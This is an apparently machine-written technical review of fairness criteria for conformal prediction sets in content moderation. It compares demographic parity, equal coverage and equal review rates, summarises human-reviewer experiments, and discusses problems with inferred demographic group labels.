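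Blum and Stangl (2019) argue in *Recovering from Biased Data* that equal opportunity handles biased data better than parity. Equal opportunity requires a classifier to approve the same share of deserving cases in each group. In their model, both groups deserve approval equally often, but some deserving cases from the disadvantaged group are randomly missing from the training data or labeled undeserving. No undeserving cases are labeled deserving. Blum and Stangl prove that training under equal opportunity recovers the most accurate classifier under fairly mild conditions, such as when the disadvantaged group supplies at most a third of the data and the best classifier is wrong less than a quarter of the time.

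In their example of parity failing, half of each group deserves approval, but half of the deserving cases from the disadvantaged group are missing from the training data. The best classifier then approves a third of that group's training cases and half of the other group's, so it violates parity on that data.

Blum and Stangl write that parity has "similar limitations" if labels are wrong but no cases are missing. This doesn't follow from their definitions. Wrong labels do not change which cases are in the data, so the best classifier still approves the same share of each group and satisfies parity. The error rates give the same condition for recovery as under equal opportunity, so their model supports parity about as well as it supports equal opportunity in this case. In moderation, wrong labels are better documented than missing cases. Cohen and colleagues set their cutoffs on unlabelled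 posts, so annotators' errors cannot distort the parity check.

The assumption that errors are random matters more. Random errors lower the scores of all innocent posts in group B in proportion, so the posts stay in the same order and only the number of removals needs correcting, which parity can do. If annotators mostly mislabel posts with strong dialect features, an innocent post in dialect may score higher than a harmful one in standard English. Under parity, group B would then have the right number of removals, but many of the removed posts would be the wrong ones.

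Biased labels also cannot show whether the true shares are equal. To check, a platform could have people who know the dialect relabel a random sample of group B's posts. If the measured share falls from 12% to 3%, most of the case against parity no longer applies. If it stays at 12%, parity with a small β will cause the misses described above.

### Equal coverage needs unequal reviews

A platform may care more about wrong decisions than about who waits. Equal coverage requires the prediction sets to contain the true label equally often in every group. The usual method, often called Mondrian calibration, runs split conformal prediction separately in each group, as Vangala and Navya did for each language. This guarantees that each group's coverage reaches the target, though it may exceed the target in some groups.

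A group whose posts are harder to classify then needs larger sets. The true label more often has a low score in that group, so the cutoff has to be lower, which also lets in more wrong labels. This is why Vangala and Navya's separate cutoffs sent so many Somali articles to a person.

Take two equally large groups and a classifier that is certain and correct about most posts but no better than a coin toss on the rest. Group A has 10 such unclear posts in every 100 and group B has 40. An overall review rate of 15% allows these two policies:

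| Policy | Reviewed in A | Reviewed in B | Coverage in A | Coverage in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal coverage | 0% | 30% | 95% | 95% |
| Equal ambiguity | 15% | 15% | 100% | 87.5% |

Under equal ambiguity, reviewers check all ten unclear posts and five clear ones from group A, while the classifier automatically decides 25 unclear posts from group B and gets half of them wrong. Equal ambiguity causes misses even without equal removal rates, and they occur in the group whose posts are harder to classify.

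Gao and colleagues turned this conflict into two theorems. One gives conditions under which equal coverage leaves a group with larger sets than a reference group. It assumes that the group already has larger sets when the reference group's cutoff is applied to everyone, and that it needs a cutoff at least as generous to reach the coverage target. A more generous cutoff never makes sets smaller, so the group's sets are still larger once coverage is equal. The proof is short because the assumptions already contain much of the conclusion.

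The other theorem covers the case where set sizes are made equal. Suppose two groups have equal coverage, with average set sizes of 1.1 and 1.3, and the operator then sets both sizes to 1.2. Coverage rises in the group that had 1.1 and falls in the group that had 1.3. The theorem gives a minimum for the resulting difference in coverage, which depends on how fast coverage and set size change as the cutoff moves. It assumes that the distribution of the true labels' scores has no gaps between the old and new cutoffs.

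Both theorems describe what usually happens. The three-label example from the previous section is an exception, with 82% coverage and an average of 1.2 labels in both groups.

Gao and colleagues also measured the conflict on real data, with a coverage target of 90%. Their figures are root mean squares over the groups, a kind of average that gives more weight to large differences.

| Data and groups | Coverage error with one cutoff | Change in set size after equalising coverage | Change in coverage after equalising size |
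|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, by gender | 0.15 points | 0.005 labels | 0.17 points |
| Sentence pairs (MultiNLI), by genre | 1.5 points | 0.053 labels | 2.1 points |
| Photographs of people (FACET), by age | 0.8 points | 0.17 labels | 2.0 points |

The conflict is negligible for the biographies, where the sets averaged barely more than one label, but larger for the photographs. With two labels and no empty sets, a change of 0.17 labels in average set size would mean 17 more or fewer reviews per 100 posts, although FACET has more than two labels.

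### Coverage against review rates

*The Coverage-Deferral Trade-Off* measures review rates directly. Tasar compared one cutoff for everyone with separate cutoffs for two groups, using five types of model and 100 random splits of each of the six datasets. The coverage target was 90%. A case went to a person for review if its set held both labels.

| Dataset | Coverage gap, one cutoff | Coverage gap, separate cutoffs | Review gap, one cutoff | Review gap, separate cutoffs |
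|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 5.0 | 1.2 | 5.1 | 12.9 |
| ACS Income | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 5.4 |
| Bank Marketing | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 1.8 | 3.3 | 5.7 | 10.8 |
| German Credit | 3.5 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 24.7 |
| Taiwan Credit | 1.1 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 7.7 |

Separate cutoffs widened the review gap on all six datasets but narrowed the coverage gap on only two. Tasar reports that the coverage gap fell by 26% on average and the review gap rose by 143%. These figures do not match the table, where the plain average goes from 2.4 to 2.2 percentage points for coverage and from 4.0 to 10.8 for reviews. Separate cutoffs therefore made reviews clearly less equal and, outside the Adult dataset, hardly made coverage more equal.

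Small samples explain part of this. The German data left only about 100 records for setting both groups' cutoffs, so chance could easily push one group's coverage well above the target. With far more data, a large platform would probably get closer to equal coverage, but its review gap would remain if one group's posts are harder to classify.

Tasar also argues that equal coverage and equal review rates are incompatible when the predicted outcome is more common in one group. The main text only sketches the proof, and the result needs further conditions. In the example where 2% of one group's posts and 12% of the other's are harmful, the platform can review 5% of each group and still cover every true label. The conflict arises when one group's posts are harder to classify, and unequal shares of harmful posts contribute only if they cause that difference in difficulty.

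The experiments used tables of personal data and simulated reviewers. In the main results, the simulated reviewers were equally accurate for both groups, and the prediction sets did not influence them. Liu and colleagues object that such a simulation cannot show whether a set helps a person decide. This criticism does not apply to the review gaps, because they do not depend on the reviewers.

Tasar warns that an audit comparing only the error rates of the classifier's single best label would find no difference between the two policies, because changing the cutoffs does not change that label. The audit would miss, for instance, that separate cutoffs sent 39.1% of one group in the German data to a person and 14.4% of the other.

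### Comparing innocent posts with innocent posts

The first example was troubling because innocent authors waited in one group and not in the other. A platform can target this directly by requiring the same ambiguity rate among innocent posts. To do so it can use the conditions from *A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness*, which compares inclusion rates only among posts with a given true label. With two labels and no empty sets, they have simple meanings:

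| Condition | What it makes equal across groups | True labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | shares of posts removed, reviewed and published | none |
| Equal coverage | share of posts whose set lacks the true label | a random sample of posts |
| Equal opportunity for "allowed" | share of innocent posts removed automatically | innocent posts |
| Equal opportunity for "harmful" | share of harmful posts published automatically | harmful posts |
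| Predictive equality for "harmful" | share of innocent posts reviewed or removed | innocent posts |

If a classifier satisfies both equal opportunity for "allowed" and predictive equality for "harmful", ambiguity is equally common among innocent posts in each group. Equal opportunity equalizes the share of innocent posts that are removed, and predictive equality equalizes the share that are reviewed or removed, so the share that are reviewed must also be equal. In the first example, equal opportunity held for both labels because the platform did not automatically remove any innocent posts or publish any harmful ones. Predictive equality failed, with 10.2% in group A and 0% in group B.

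A platform that satisfies these conditions will usually have unequal review rates overall. Suppose that in both groups 5% of innocent posts and 40% of harmful posts go to a reviewer. The overall rate is 5.7% in group A and 9.2% in group B, only because a larger share of group B's posts are harmful.

The Conformal Fairness method may use more generous cutoffs to keep the differences between groups within its tolerance, and this can make the sets much larger. In census data with four income classes and nine racial groups, the researchers aimed for the four-fifths rule, a US guideline under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's. With one common way of scoring labels, the method raised the ratio from 0.36 to 0.80 but increased the average set from 2.1 to 2.7 labels.

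Conditions on harmful posts also take much more labelling to check than conditions on innocent ones. The platform has to label about 510 random posts from group A to get 500 innocent ones, but 25,000 to get 500 harmful ones. Combining attributes leaves even fewer labelled posts in each group. When the researchers split about 2,200 calibration records from a social network by region, gender and label, each part had fewer than a few hundred records, and the differences slightly exceeded a tolerance of 0.1.

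Biased labels also affect these conditions. If annotators mark innocent dialect posts as harmful, those posts drop out of the innocent sample. The innocent group B posts that remain are easy for annotators and classifiers to label, so an audit may find equal treatment even while many dialect speakers wait for a decision on their posts.

An audit can also mislead when the groups write about different topics. Suppose 5% of group A's posts about sport and 30% of its posts about politics are ambiguous, compared with 4% and 28% in group B. If group A writes mostly about sport (80%) and group B mostly about politics (80%), the overall rates are 10.0% and 23.2%, although group B's rate is lower on both topics. *Tilted Mondrian* reports many such reversals in average set size. In census data from 2014, the overall comparison of men and women strongly contradicted the comparison within an education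 level in 94 cases. Reweighting the data to make the two groups more alike left only one such case.

Equal coverage for broad groups can hide differences in the same way. Even with separate cutoffs for men and women, coverage in the biographies differed by up to 16.1 points within a single occupation. The paper's method, which adjusts scores within occupations, reduced the largest difference to 9.0 points.

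### The case for each criterion

Demographic parity makes most sense for a platform that distrusts its labels and has independent reasons to think that its groups break the rules about equally often. The platform also needs enough reviewers to handle the measured difference between the groups' shares of harmful content. Otherwise it has to make automatic decisions that contradict its own classifier's predictions, mostly about the smaller group.

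Equalising only the ambiguity rate avoids most of these decisions and needs no labels either. But few people would object if users who post harmful content waited longer than others. The overall rate matters mainly as a stand-in for the rate among innocent posts, and the first example shows that it can be a very poor one.

Zhou and Sesia (2024), in *Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups*, argue for equal coverage on the grounds that larger sets show decision-makers where a model is less reliable, so that people can be more careful there. To avoid splitting the data into too many groups, their method looks for the attribute whose worst-off group has the most misses and equalises coverage only for that attribute. On a moderation platform, this argument for equal coverage depends on fast and accurate reviews. If the queue is long, the group that gets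 more careful review also waits longer. Experiments with people, which the next section describes, cast further doubt on the argument.

If waiting is the main concern and the platform has labels it trusts, an equal ambiguity rate among innocent posts seems the best target. It allows more reviews in a group with more harmful posts, and checking it takes only a modest labelled sample from each group. Equal opportunity for "allowed" does not prevent unequal waits. A set with both labels contains "allowed", so a platform could send every innocent post from group B to a reviewer and still satisfy it.

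## Do human reviewers decide more fairly when prediction sets are equal in size?

Zhou and Sesia's argument for equal coverage depends on the assumption that a larger prediction set makes people more careful, which protects the group that receives it. In experiments with people, however, larger sets mostly helped less. Groups tended to benefit more equally when their sets had similar average sizes, but there were clear exceptions. The experiments were also about occupations and tones of voice rather than harmful content.

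### Trials with 600 people

Cresswell and colleagues presented these experiments in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance and recruited 600 paid participants, who gave 50 answers each. Some participants saw a photograph of a person for one second and chose the person's occupation from 20 options. Others read a short biography and chose from ten occupations, or listened to a voice recording and chose from eight emotions. The researchers grouped the photographs by the age of the person shown, the biographies by the gender of the person described and the recordings by the gender of the speaker.

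Chance decided whether a participant worked unaided or saw a prediction set with every item. There were three kinds of set, all designed for about 90% coverage:

- Average-size sets contain every label whose score exceeds a single cutoff, which the researchers chose to give a certain average size.
- Ordinary conformal sets also use one cutoff for everyone, but split conformal prediction chooses it.
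- Equal-coverage sets use a separate conformal cutoff for each group.

The participants knew the intended coverage but did not see the classifier's scores.

Cresswell and colleagues did not ask whether people were equally accurate for every group. They asked whether the sets improved accuracy equally. Let p be the share of correct answers for a group when people saw sets, and c the share when they worked unaided. The benefit to that group is the odds ratio

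OR = [p / (1 − p)] / [c / (1 − c)].

An odds ratio of 1 means that the sets made no difference. Disparate impact is the largest odds ratio among the groups divided by the smallest, so a value of 1 means that all groups benefited equally. The researchers estimated these ratios with a regression that accounts for item difficulty and for multiple answers from the same person.

| Task | Kind of set | Coverage gap (points) | Size gap (labels) | Disparate impact |
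|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, by age | average-size | 5.8 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| | ordinary conformal | 11.4 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| | equal-coverage | 2.6 | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| Biographies, by gender | average-size | 3.3 | 0.01 | 1.34 |
| | ordinary conformal | 2.7 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| | equal-coverage | 0.0 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| Speech, by gender | average-size | 2.8 | 0.12 | 1.02 |
| | ordinary conformal | 3.9 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
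| | equal-coverage | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.28 |

On all three tasks, equal-coverage sets had a larger disparate impact than ordinary conformal sets. Cresswell and colleagues attribute this to set size, since equal coverage requires larger sets for a group that is harder to classify. On the photographs, equalising coverage raised the largest difference in average set size between groups from 0.75 to 3.16 labels. Small sets help people more than large ones, and a single label helps most, so the group that the classifier already handled well gains the most.

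The photograph results fit this explanation. With equal-coverage sets, the odds of a correct answer were 37% higher than without help for the youngest group and 9% lower for the oldest, although the drop was not statistically significant. Across the nine combinations of task and set, differences in benefit between groups rose with differences in average set size and in the share of single-label sets, but showed no clear relation to differences in coverage.

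### Equal size was not enough

The biographies give the weakest evidence that equal set sizes make decisions fairer. Average-size sets differed by only 0.01 labels between women and men, yet their disparate impact was 1.34, about the same as for equal-coverage sets. The average-size sets raised the odds of a correct answer by 91% for biographies of women and 42% for biographies of men. The photographs are also an exception, since average-size sets had a larger size gap than ordinary conformal sets but a smaller disparate impact.

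Chance could explain some of this. Disparate impact cannot be below 1, so random variation makes the sets look less fair than they are. In the biography task, each gender accounted for about 1,250 answers per condition. If 70% of answers were correct and answers were independent, two groups with identical benefits would show a disparate impact of about 1.1 on average. The 1.12 for ordinary conformal sets is therefore no evidence of unfairness. Chance would produce a value as high as 1.34 in about one experiment in fifty, so that value is harder to dismiss. The photographs are less informative because the oldest group accounted for only about 160 answers per condition. The best evidence against equal coverage is that it did worse than ordinary conformal sets on all three tasks, although chance alone would produce that result one time in eight.

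Groups with equal average set sizes can also differ in how many of their sets hold a single label, the kind that helps people most. Sizes might also differ within occupations, but *Tilted Mondrian*, by some of the same researchers, provides some evidence against this explanation. It used a different classifier and separate conformal cutoffs for women and men, and the largest size gap within any occupation was 0.065 labels. An adjustment meant to shrink such gaps only reduced this one to 0.063.

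The result for biographies is relevant because the average-size rule is the single pooled cutoff that Cohen and colleagues used as their baseline. Adding demographic parity would have closed a size gap of only 0.01 labels, but could have changed the sets' contents considerably. Some occupations are more common among the dataset's women and others among its men, so parity would have added improbable labels to some sets and removed probable ones from others. Cresswell and colleagues did not test such sets, so their results do not show whether people would decide more fairly with them.

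### Language models in place of reviewers

Trials with people are expensive, so Liu and colleagues had language models answer instead. A model received the item, the full list of labels and a prediction set, and gave four to eight independent answers. The 60,000 model answers for the biographies cost 82 cents, while the 30,000 human answers cost about £1,500. Liu and colleagues presented this work at ICML, another machine learning conference, in 2026.

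They first checked whether the models reproduced the human results. They report disparate impact as a percentage, so 1.26 becomes 26%.

| Task | People, ordinary sets | People, equal-coverage sets | Models, ordinary sets | Models, equal-coverage sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 26% | 51% | 9.0% | 38% |
| Biographies | 12% | 33% | 6.9% | 8.1% |
| Speech | 1.0% | 28% | 11% | 79% |

Equal-coverage sets are less fair in both the model and human results, but by different amounts. On the biographies, the two results point in the same direction only when the regression includes a term that Liu and colleagues added for how often the model chose a label from the set. Without this term, the model result was 27.4% for ordinary sets and 9.9% for equal-coverage sets, the opposite of the human result. They gave this mismatch as one reason for including the term, so the biographies cannot count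 as an independent check.

They then compared five kinds of set and added a task with five racial groups, predicting a person's income bracket from census data. One new kind clusters labels with similar score distributions and gives each cluster its own cutoff, the same for all user groups. Another clusters user groups instead of labels. "Backward" sets limit the size of each set and let coverage vary. Each cell below gives the size gap in labels, followed by the disparate impact.

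| Kind of set | Photographs | Biographies | Speech | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal | 0.74; 9.0% | 0.05; 6.9% | 0.04; 10.5% | 0.26; 19.4% |
| Equal-coverage | 2.68; 37.7% | 0.47; 8.1% | 0.58; 79.2% | 1.08; 17.5% |
| Label clusters | 0.36; 13.5% | 0.03; 1.6% | 0.01; 12.1% | 0.27; 7.2% |
| Group clusters | 1.28; 14.5% | 0.42; 12.5% | 0.59; 110.3% | 0.41; 23.1% |
| Backward | 0.05; 8.5% | 0.03; 0.3% | 0.01; 17.0% | 0.01; 19.7% |
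| **Correlation of size gap and disparate impact** | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that equal set size is associated with fairer outcomes, but this holds for only three tasks, with practically no correlation on the income data. In that task, backward sets had nearly identical sizes across groups and were about as unfair as ordinary sets, while label clusters had about the same size gap as ordinary sets and were much fairer. The income task may be a poor test, because the model predicted the right bracket only 15% to 20% of the time. The results are also noisy. When Liu and colleagues resampled the speech results, the average disparate impact of ordinary sets was 24.6%, not 10.5%.

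Backward sets also show that making sets equal in size can make them less useful. On the biographies, every backward set held more than one label or none, and backward sets raised accuracy by only 0.5 percentage points, compared with 1.8 points for ordinary sets. If a two-label harm classifier never returned a single label, every post would go to a reviewer.

Which method is fairer also depends on how fairness is measured. On the photographs, the model working without sets was 18.0 points more accurate for the best-off age group than for the worst-off. Label clusters reduced this gap to 14.5 points, largely because accuracy for the oldest group rose from 65.3% to 72.9%. With backward sets the gap was 18.4 points, but disparate impact was lower than with label clusters. An operator who wants decisions to be equally accurate for everyone would therefore prefer label clusters, and one who wants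 the sets to help everyone equally would prefer backward sets.

### Why clustering labels can reduce the size gap

Liu and colleagues also proved a bound on the size gap between two groups, a and b. Let r(y, a) be the average set size for items from group a with true label y. The size gap is at most the sum of these terms:

- the largest difference in r(y, a) between two labels in the same cluster,
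- the largest difference in average set size between two clusters, within group a, and
- |Σ_y P(y | b) · (r(y, a) − r(y, b))|, the average difference between the groups for items with the same true label.

Two groups can have different average set sizes because they have different mixes of true labels, or because their sets differ in size even for the same true label. The first two terms bound the effect of the label mix, and the last term measures the remaining difference.

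With more clusters, the labels within each cluster become more alike, so the first term shrinks. But each cutoff is set using fewer calibration items, which makes it less reliable and tends to increase the differences between clusters. On the biographies and speech recordings, two clusters gave the smallest size gap. On the speech recordings, the last term was generally the largest, and clustering cannot remove it if a classifier is less certain about one group's items.

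The bound gives no reason to use clusters in a harm classifier with two labels. The difference in average set size between harmful and innocent posts is the first term if "harmful" and "allowed" share a cluster, and the second term if each label has its own. The other term is zero in both cases. Separate cutoffs may still change the set sizes, but we can't tell from the bound in which direction.

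Liu and colleagues advise operators to avoid cutoffs that depend on the user group, because equal-coverage methods use them in a way that makes set sizes less equal. The parity method also uses such cutoffs, but it makes average set sizes equal, so this is not a strong objection to it.

### From a list of suggestions to a review queue

Every item in these experiments had one correct answer, and participants were told it after each response, so they could learn how much to trust the sets. Moderators often judge posts that reasonable people disagree about, and they may never learn whether they were right.

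More importantly, participants judged every item, including those with a single label, and short sets made them more accurate. On a platform, posts with a single label usually get no human review. If the classifier has only two possible labels, every post in the review queue has the same set, "harmful, allowed", so the reviewer learns only that the classifier did not rule out either label.

The people making the decisions also affect how much fairness depends on set size or coverage. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) describes two extremes of decision maker. An expert always recognises the true label if the set contains it, so only coverage matters. A guesser picks a label from the set at random, so size matters as well.

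In the earlier moderation example, the classifier is uncertain about 10 of 100 posts in group A and 40 in group B. Reviewers receive 30 posts from group B and none from group A under equal coverage, and 15 from each group under equal ambiguity. The table gives the share of correct final decisions.

| Reviewers' accuracy | Equal coverage (A, B) | Gap | Equal ambiguity (A, B) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
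| 100% (experts) | 95%, 95% | 0 points | 100%, 87.5% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 95%, 89% | 6 points | 97%, 84.5% | 12.5 points |
| 50% (guessers) | 95%, 80% | 15 points | 92.5%, 80% | 12.5 points |

Equal coverage leaves the smaller accuracy gap between groups if reviewers are right more than about 58% of the time. Part of the apparent disagreement with the trials comes from how fairness is measured. Without reviewers, 95% of decisions would be right in group A and 80% in group B. With reviewers who are right 80% of the time, equal coverage raises accuracy by 9 points in group B but leaves it unchanged in group A, while equal ambiguity raises it by 2 points in group A and 4.5 in group B. Equal ambiguity therefore spreads the benefit more evenly, but equal coverage helps group B more, where decisions are less accurate.

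### How people use a model's output

It is not yet known whether reviewers pass that 58% mark. *ComplLLM* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 232 people judged whether conversations between people and chatbots were toxic. The correct answer was the majority vote of a large pool of annotators. Participants always saw the verdict of one demographic group of annotators, and in some conditions also received help from a model.

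| Additional help | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| none | 49.8% | 46.0% to 53.9% |
| a model's direct prediction | 48.2% | 43.8% to 52.3% |
| cues from an existing method | 48.0% | 44.0% to 51.9% |
| cues chosen to complement the verdict | 60.9% | 56.7% to 65.1% |

The direct prediction did not help, although it came from the model that could in theory have improved decisions the most. Descriptions of relevant features of the conversation did help when the annotators' verdict did not already reflect those features. A platform may therefore help reviewers more by telling them what to look for than by showing them a label or a prediction set. The experiment did not compare groups of users, and trained moderators may do better than these participants. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that reviewers will correct most of a classifier's mistakes.

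Reviewers may also accept a model's suggestions too easily. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-generated suggestions. When participants had to correct the errors they flagged, they engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. If overruling a harm classifier takes more effort than agreeing with it, moderators may leave more errors uncorrected. This would do the most harm to groups for which the classifier's best guess is more often wrong. A platform could reduce the risk by hiding the best guess until the reviewer has decided.

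But low confidence can mislead reviewers too. According to *Are you sure?*, some moderation models had low confidence when predicting minority annotators' labels, even though the predictions were accurate. A reviewer who treats low confidence as a sign of error might overrule correct predictions.

A model's advice can reduce some human biases and strengthen others. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to judge disputes between customers and merchants on a Chinese review platform. Half of them saw suggestions presented as coming from an AI, which the researchers had actually written using crowd moderators' judgements. To test for bias, the researchers added features to one side's statement, such as a threat, an offer of compensation or a reference to the rules.

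Without suggestions, five of these features shifted judgements towards the merchant, often even when they appeared in the customer's statement. With suggestions, the effect of threats fell by more than half and the effect of expert language was no longer significant, but the effect of citing rules roughly doubled. References to outside authorities, which had no significant effect without suggestions, also shifted judgements towards the merchant. One participant trusted these references more, assuming the AI had checked them. The disputes were about service rather than harmful content, and the suggestions were not prediction sets.

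### Who the reviewers are

Equal review rates do not make decisions fair if reviewers misjudge one group's posts. Research by Sap and colleagues suggests that annotators' dialect knowledge and beliefs can affect their toxicity ratings, and the same could be true of moderators. None of the experiments in this section compared reviewers who know a dialect with reviewers who do not.

The evidence on age and gender is weak. Li and colleagues found that references to rules significantly influenced participants under about 26 but not older ones, while offers of compensation significantly influenced only the older participants. Men and women also responded to different features. But only 25 people judged the disputes without suggestions, and an effect that is significant in one subgroup but not in another does not show that the subgroups differ. In the much larger *Bias in the Loop* experiment,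 attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics did. Sceptical participants found errors more reliably, while those who favoured automation relied too much on the suggestions.

Workload may also affect how fairly reviewers decide. Li and colleagues cite field research in which vague policies and time pressure led moderators to be stricter with people who write bluntly or in vernacular. A platform that raises β sends more posts to review. If it does not also hire more reviewers, dialect speakers could receive worse decisions even if they wait no longer than everyone else.

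## Can a platform apply the method without knowing users' groups?

To apply the parity rule of Cohen and colleagues, a platform needs authors' groups in its calibration data to find the cutoffs, and the author's group for every new post to decide which cutoffs apply. Researchers call this setting "awareness". Under "unawareness", the classifier does not receive the group when it makes a prediction, and the formula of Cohen and colleagues does not cover that case.

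A platform can usually tell what language a post is in, but it often doesn't know the author's ethnicity, religion or gender. It would have to ask users, guess, or choose groups that it can identify from the text.

### Where group labels could come from

The most direct way to learn users' groups is to ask them, which also lets them decide how to describe themselves. But many people are reluctant to share this information with large institutions, and those who volunteer it may not represent their group, as Dong and Wang (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*. Users also have a reason to lie once their answer affects moderation. In the earlier example with twenty posts, a troll in group A would benefit from claiming to be in group B, where the cutoff for "harmful" is higher.

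A platform could instead infer the group from names. In 2013 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used such estimates to look for racial disparities in car loans. This would probably work worse on social media, where usernames are often invented. A platform could also use dialect, which is visible in the post itself, but someone who writes in dialect to friends and in standard English to a newspaper would be put in different groups from one post to the next.

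Dong and Wang distinguish between estimating gender to audit a system in the aggregate, which they call imputation, and predicting it for other purposes. They argue that all gender prediction is illegitimate to some degree because it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender. Imputation can still validly measure discrimination against women, but not against transgender and nonbinary people. They would accept imputation only where other reasonable means cannot bring the same benefits. By their definitions, choosing a cutoff for each post based on the presumed gender of the post's author goes beyond imputation because it acts on individuals.

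A platform can easily detect which groups a post mentions, but those mentions are weak evidence of who wrote it. It can also easily detect the post's language, without guessing anything about the author.

### What a wrong label does

Suppose that groups A and B are equally large and the platform infers the wrong group for 20% of the authors in each. Suppose also that within each group these mistakes are independent of a post's score, and that at any relevant cutoff the share of sets containing "harmful" is 40 percentage points higher for group B than for group A.

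With one cutoff for everyone, "harmful" appears in 20% of group A's sets and 60% of group B's. Of the authors the platform assigns to group A, 80% belong to it, so their measured rate is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 60% = 28%. The same calculation gives 52% for those assigned to group B. The platform therefore measures a gap of 24 points instead of 40.

It now chooses a cutoff for each presumed group that brings the measured rate to 40%:

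- Among presumed members of group A, the rate becomes 32% for real members and 72% for authors who belong to group B.
- Among presumed members of group B, it becomes 48% for real members and 8% for authors who belong to group A.

The true rate in group A is then 0.8 × 32% + 0.2 × 8% = 27.2%, and in group B it is 0.2 × 72% + 0.8 × 48% = 52.8%. A gap of 25.6 points remains, although the rates are equal in the platform's own figures. Under these assumptions, an error rate of e leaves 4e(1 − e) of the original gap, which is 64% for an error rate of 20%, 36% for 10% and 19% for 5%.

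The ambiguity rate has the same problem. In an earlier example, 10% of group A's posts and 40% of group B's were unclear, and the platform reviewed 15% of all posts. If it reviews 15% of each presumed group, again with 20% of the group labels wrong, it reviews 8.4% of group A's posts and 21.6% of group B's. Without a fairness rule, it would have reviewed 6% and 24%.

Audits that rely on inferred groups also tend to understate disparities. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) reports that using inferred race in a regression shrinks the estimated disparities towards the majority group, even when the inference is accurate overall. According to *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025), earlier work found that the error in a measured disparity is proportional to the error in the labels and to the true disparity. In the example, the measured gap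 is 16 points too small, which is twice the error rate times the true gap.

The assumption that mistakes are unrelated to scores is doubtful. If a platform infers the group from dialect, and dialect also raises the harm score, the users it misclassifies will have unusual scores for their group. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample of this kind, in which the inferred group is correct for 80% of one group and everyone in the other. The numerical prediction satisfies parity exactly between the inferred groups, yet 40% of one true group and 60% of the other receive a prediction in the lower half of the range.

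A sample of posts with reliable group labels, perhaps from volunteers, helps. The table compares four ways of using the groups in the example with a 20% error rate.

| How the platform sets and applies the cutoffs | "Harmful" in A's sets | "Harmful" in B's sets |
|---|---|---|
| One cutoff for everyone | 20% | 60% |
| Inferred groups for both steps | 27.2% | 52.8% |
| True groups to set the cutoffs, inferred groups to apply them | 32% | 48% |
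| Inferred groups to apply them, with cutoffs tuned until the true groups' rates match in the sample | 40% | 40% |

The last option achieves parity in the group's average by overcorrecting. Group B's sets contain "harmful" for 27.5% of posts if the platform has recognised the author's group and for 90% if it has not, assuming that scores are spread evenly within each group. Someone from group B who writes like a typical member of group A is therefore much more likely to have "harmful" in the set for their post than someone whose group the platform recognises.

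### Experiments with missing and inferred groups

The example may be too pessimistic for models that a developer retrains. Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2023), in *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime*, trained a model on a fifth of each dataset to infer group membership, then used its guesses to train fair classifiers on the rest. They also measured each guess's uncertainty. In one version they imposed the fairness condition only on people whose group the model could infer confidently, and in another they gave confident guesses more weight.

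The table shows accuracy, then the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions, for the Adult income dataset and the COMPAS reoffending dataset. The inferred group was correct for 85% of people in Adult and 72% in COMPAS.

| Training | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness condition | 85.1%; 17.1 points | 68.1%; 28.5 points |
| True groups | 82.9%; 0.5 points | 63.4%; 3.2 points |
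| Inferred groups | 82.9%; 0.9 points | 63.4%; 4.9 points |
| Confident guesses only | 83.0%; 0.7 points | 67.6%; 8.5 points |
| Guesses weighted by confidence | 84.6%; 3.2 points | 67.2%; 2.7 points |

Using inferred groups closed most of the gap even on COMPAS, where more than a quarter of them were wrong. A likely reason is that the groups were inferred from the same features the classifier used for its predictions. When a classifier stops relying on those features, its predictions also depend much less on the true group. The parity rule adjusts cutoffs afterwards, which doesn't change what the classifier relies on, so a platform shouldn't expect it to work as well with inferred groups.

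Kenfack and colleagues also trained models without any fairness condition, using only people whose group was hard to infer. This reduced the gap to 10.6 points on Adult but only to 27.2 on COMPAS. This approach avoids enforcing fairness on guessed groups, but the platform still has to guess people's groups to decide whom to leave out.

Missing group labels seem to do less damage than wrong ones. *FairSplit* (2026) reports tests of a training method on photographs of celebrities. Ordinary training left a parity gap of 52.8. With 30% of the group labels missing, the new method still reduced the gap to 28.0. The result was about the same with 10% of the labels wrong (28.3), but with 30% wrong the benefit disappeared.

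This suggests leaving a label blank when the guess is uncertain. But the parity rule still needs a cutoff for authors whose group is blank. If the platform treats "unknown" as another group, it can match that group's average rate to the others, but members of A and B within it may still have very different rates. This could affect most members of a minority if most of them prefer not to state their ethnicity.

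### Using groups only for calibration

A platform can also keep the group out of the deployed classifier by using group data offline to choose a rule that depends only on the post. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) takes this approach to proxies, which are features that reveal a person's group. It uses demographic data to test for proxies and to train a component that adjusts for them, but the final model never receives those data.

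For prediction sets, the best rule of this kind follows from the same derivation as the original parity rule. Since the platform doesn't know the group, it averages the groups' adjustments, weighting each by the probability that an author of this post belongs to that group:

p_k(x) ≥ λ + Σ_s γ_{k,s} · P(S = s | x) / π_s.

Here p_k(x) is the probability of label k given only the post. Suppose the base cutoff is 0.35 and the adjustments for "harmful" are −0.15 for group A and +0.15 for group B. A post that has a 70% chance of coming from group B then gets a cutoff of 0.35 − 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.41. (The right adjustments will generally differ from those for known groups.)

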